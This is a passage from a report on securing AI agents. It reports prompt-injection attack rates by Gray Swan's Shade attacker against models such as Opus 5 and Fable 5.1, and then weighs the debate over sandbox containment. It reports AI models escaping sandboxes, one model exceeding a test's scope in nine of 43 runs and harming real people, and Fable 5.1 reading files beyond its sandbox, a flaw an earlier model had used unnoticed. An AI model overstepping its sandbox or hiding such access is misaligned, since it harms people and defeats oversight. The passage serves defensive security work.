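The choice of attacker can affect results even more. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves its methods through practice. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. An older version succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5, and a newer version, with longer and more varied training, succeeded in 90.9%. Against Fable 5.1, the rate rose from 9.3% to 56.9%, so Fable 5.1 looked more vulnerable than Opus 5 to the older version and less vulnerable to the newer one. Detectors that inspect tool results reduced the newer version's success rate to 18.2% against Opus 5 and 12.8% against Fable 5.1.

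Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and repeated attempts may expose them. But anyone with a free account can practise on the shop's assistant, so it is also useful to limit the number of chats per customer.

In the Shade tests, Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests with the old version and 2,826 with the new one, and no attack on those requests succeeded. The formula gives upper bounds of 0.8% and 0.1% on the success rate. But a safety classifier had diverted the other requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the ones Fable 5.1 answered may have been less dangerous. In the newer test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 used requests that Opus 4.8 answered. An operator should therefore test the complete service it is buying, including any model that answers in place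 of the advertised one.

A low success rate per attempt can also hide how many tasks are vulnerable. Only 0.3% of the older Shade's attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, but those successes occurred in seven of the 40 scenarios. The shop should record both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

Injection tests measure how often a model goes wrong. Security specialists disagree about whether a sandbox can still contain a highly capable model once it has. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addressed the question in September 2026 by judging between other people's arguments. He starts from the Hugging Face incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Google.

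The case against relying on a sandbox is that capable models can find flaws its designers missed. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) predicts that this approach "won't work". He quotes Trail of Bits, whose August tests used GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work. The firm concluded that a standard virtual machine has too large an attack surface to contain such an agent, and that even a harmless feature like a display adds to that surface.

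This is a strong argument against using a standard virtual machine as the only barrier, but a weaker one against sandboxes in general, because the agents in those tests did not escape from a Firecracker microVM. That is only one set of tests, though, and a later model might escape.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent layers of control around the company's own attacking agents and reports that no agent has ever escaped. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. The value of a clean record also depends on how many serious escape attempts it includes. Thirty trials without an escape would be compatible with an escape rate of up to nearly 10%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

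The Coalition for Secure AI questions how much the year's incidents reveal about sandboxes, since most of the cases it lists did not involve an agent escaping. Anthropic's four break-ins involved no escape because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same is true of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Better isolation technology would not have helped in either case, but an acceptance test or a stricter allowlist might have.

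In *AI safety vs security*, Alderson also takes the escapes as a sign that AI companies have focused on the model's behaviour, through measures such as classifiers, and neglected the engineering of the boundary. He distinguishes detecting an escape from preventing one.

Sandboxes would face fewer escape attempts if models were better behaved. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model tried to escape less often in controlled tests but became better at finding software flaws, so any escape it does attempt may be more likely to succeed. Tests can also miss escapes. One of Anthropic's outside testers caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox, then looked back and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw unnoticed. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity.

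The disagreement depends partly on what the sandbox has to contain. A company that instructs a model to find security flaws should plan for it to break through any single barrier. The shop's assistant has no such instructions, but strangers can use capable models to write the files they upload, so the shop's risk grows as those models improve. The shop should install sandbox updates promptly and run the microVMs on a separate server that holds no order data or payment keys and cannot connect to the internet. An attacker who escaped from a microVM could still reach other customers' spreadsheets being processed on that server, but would have to get past another barrier to reach the orders.
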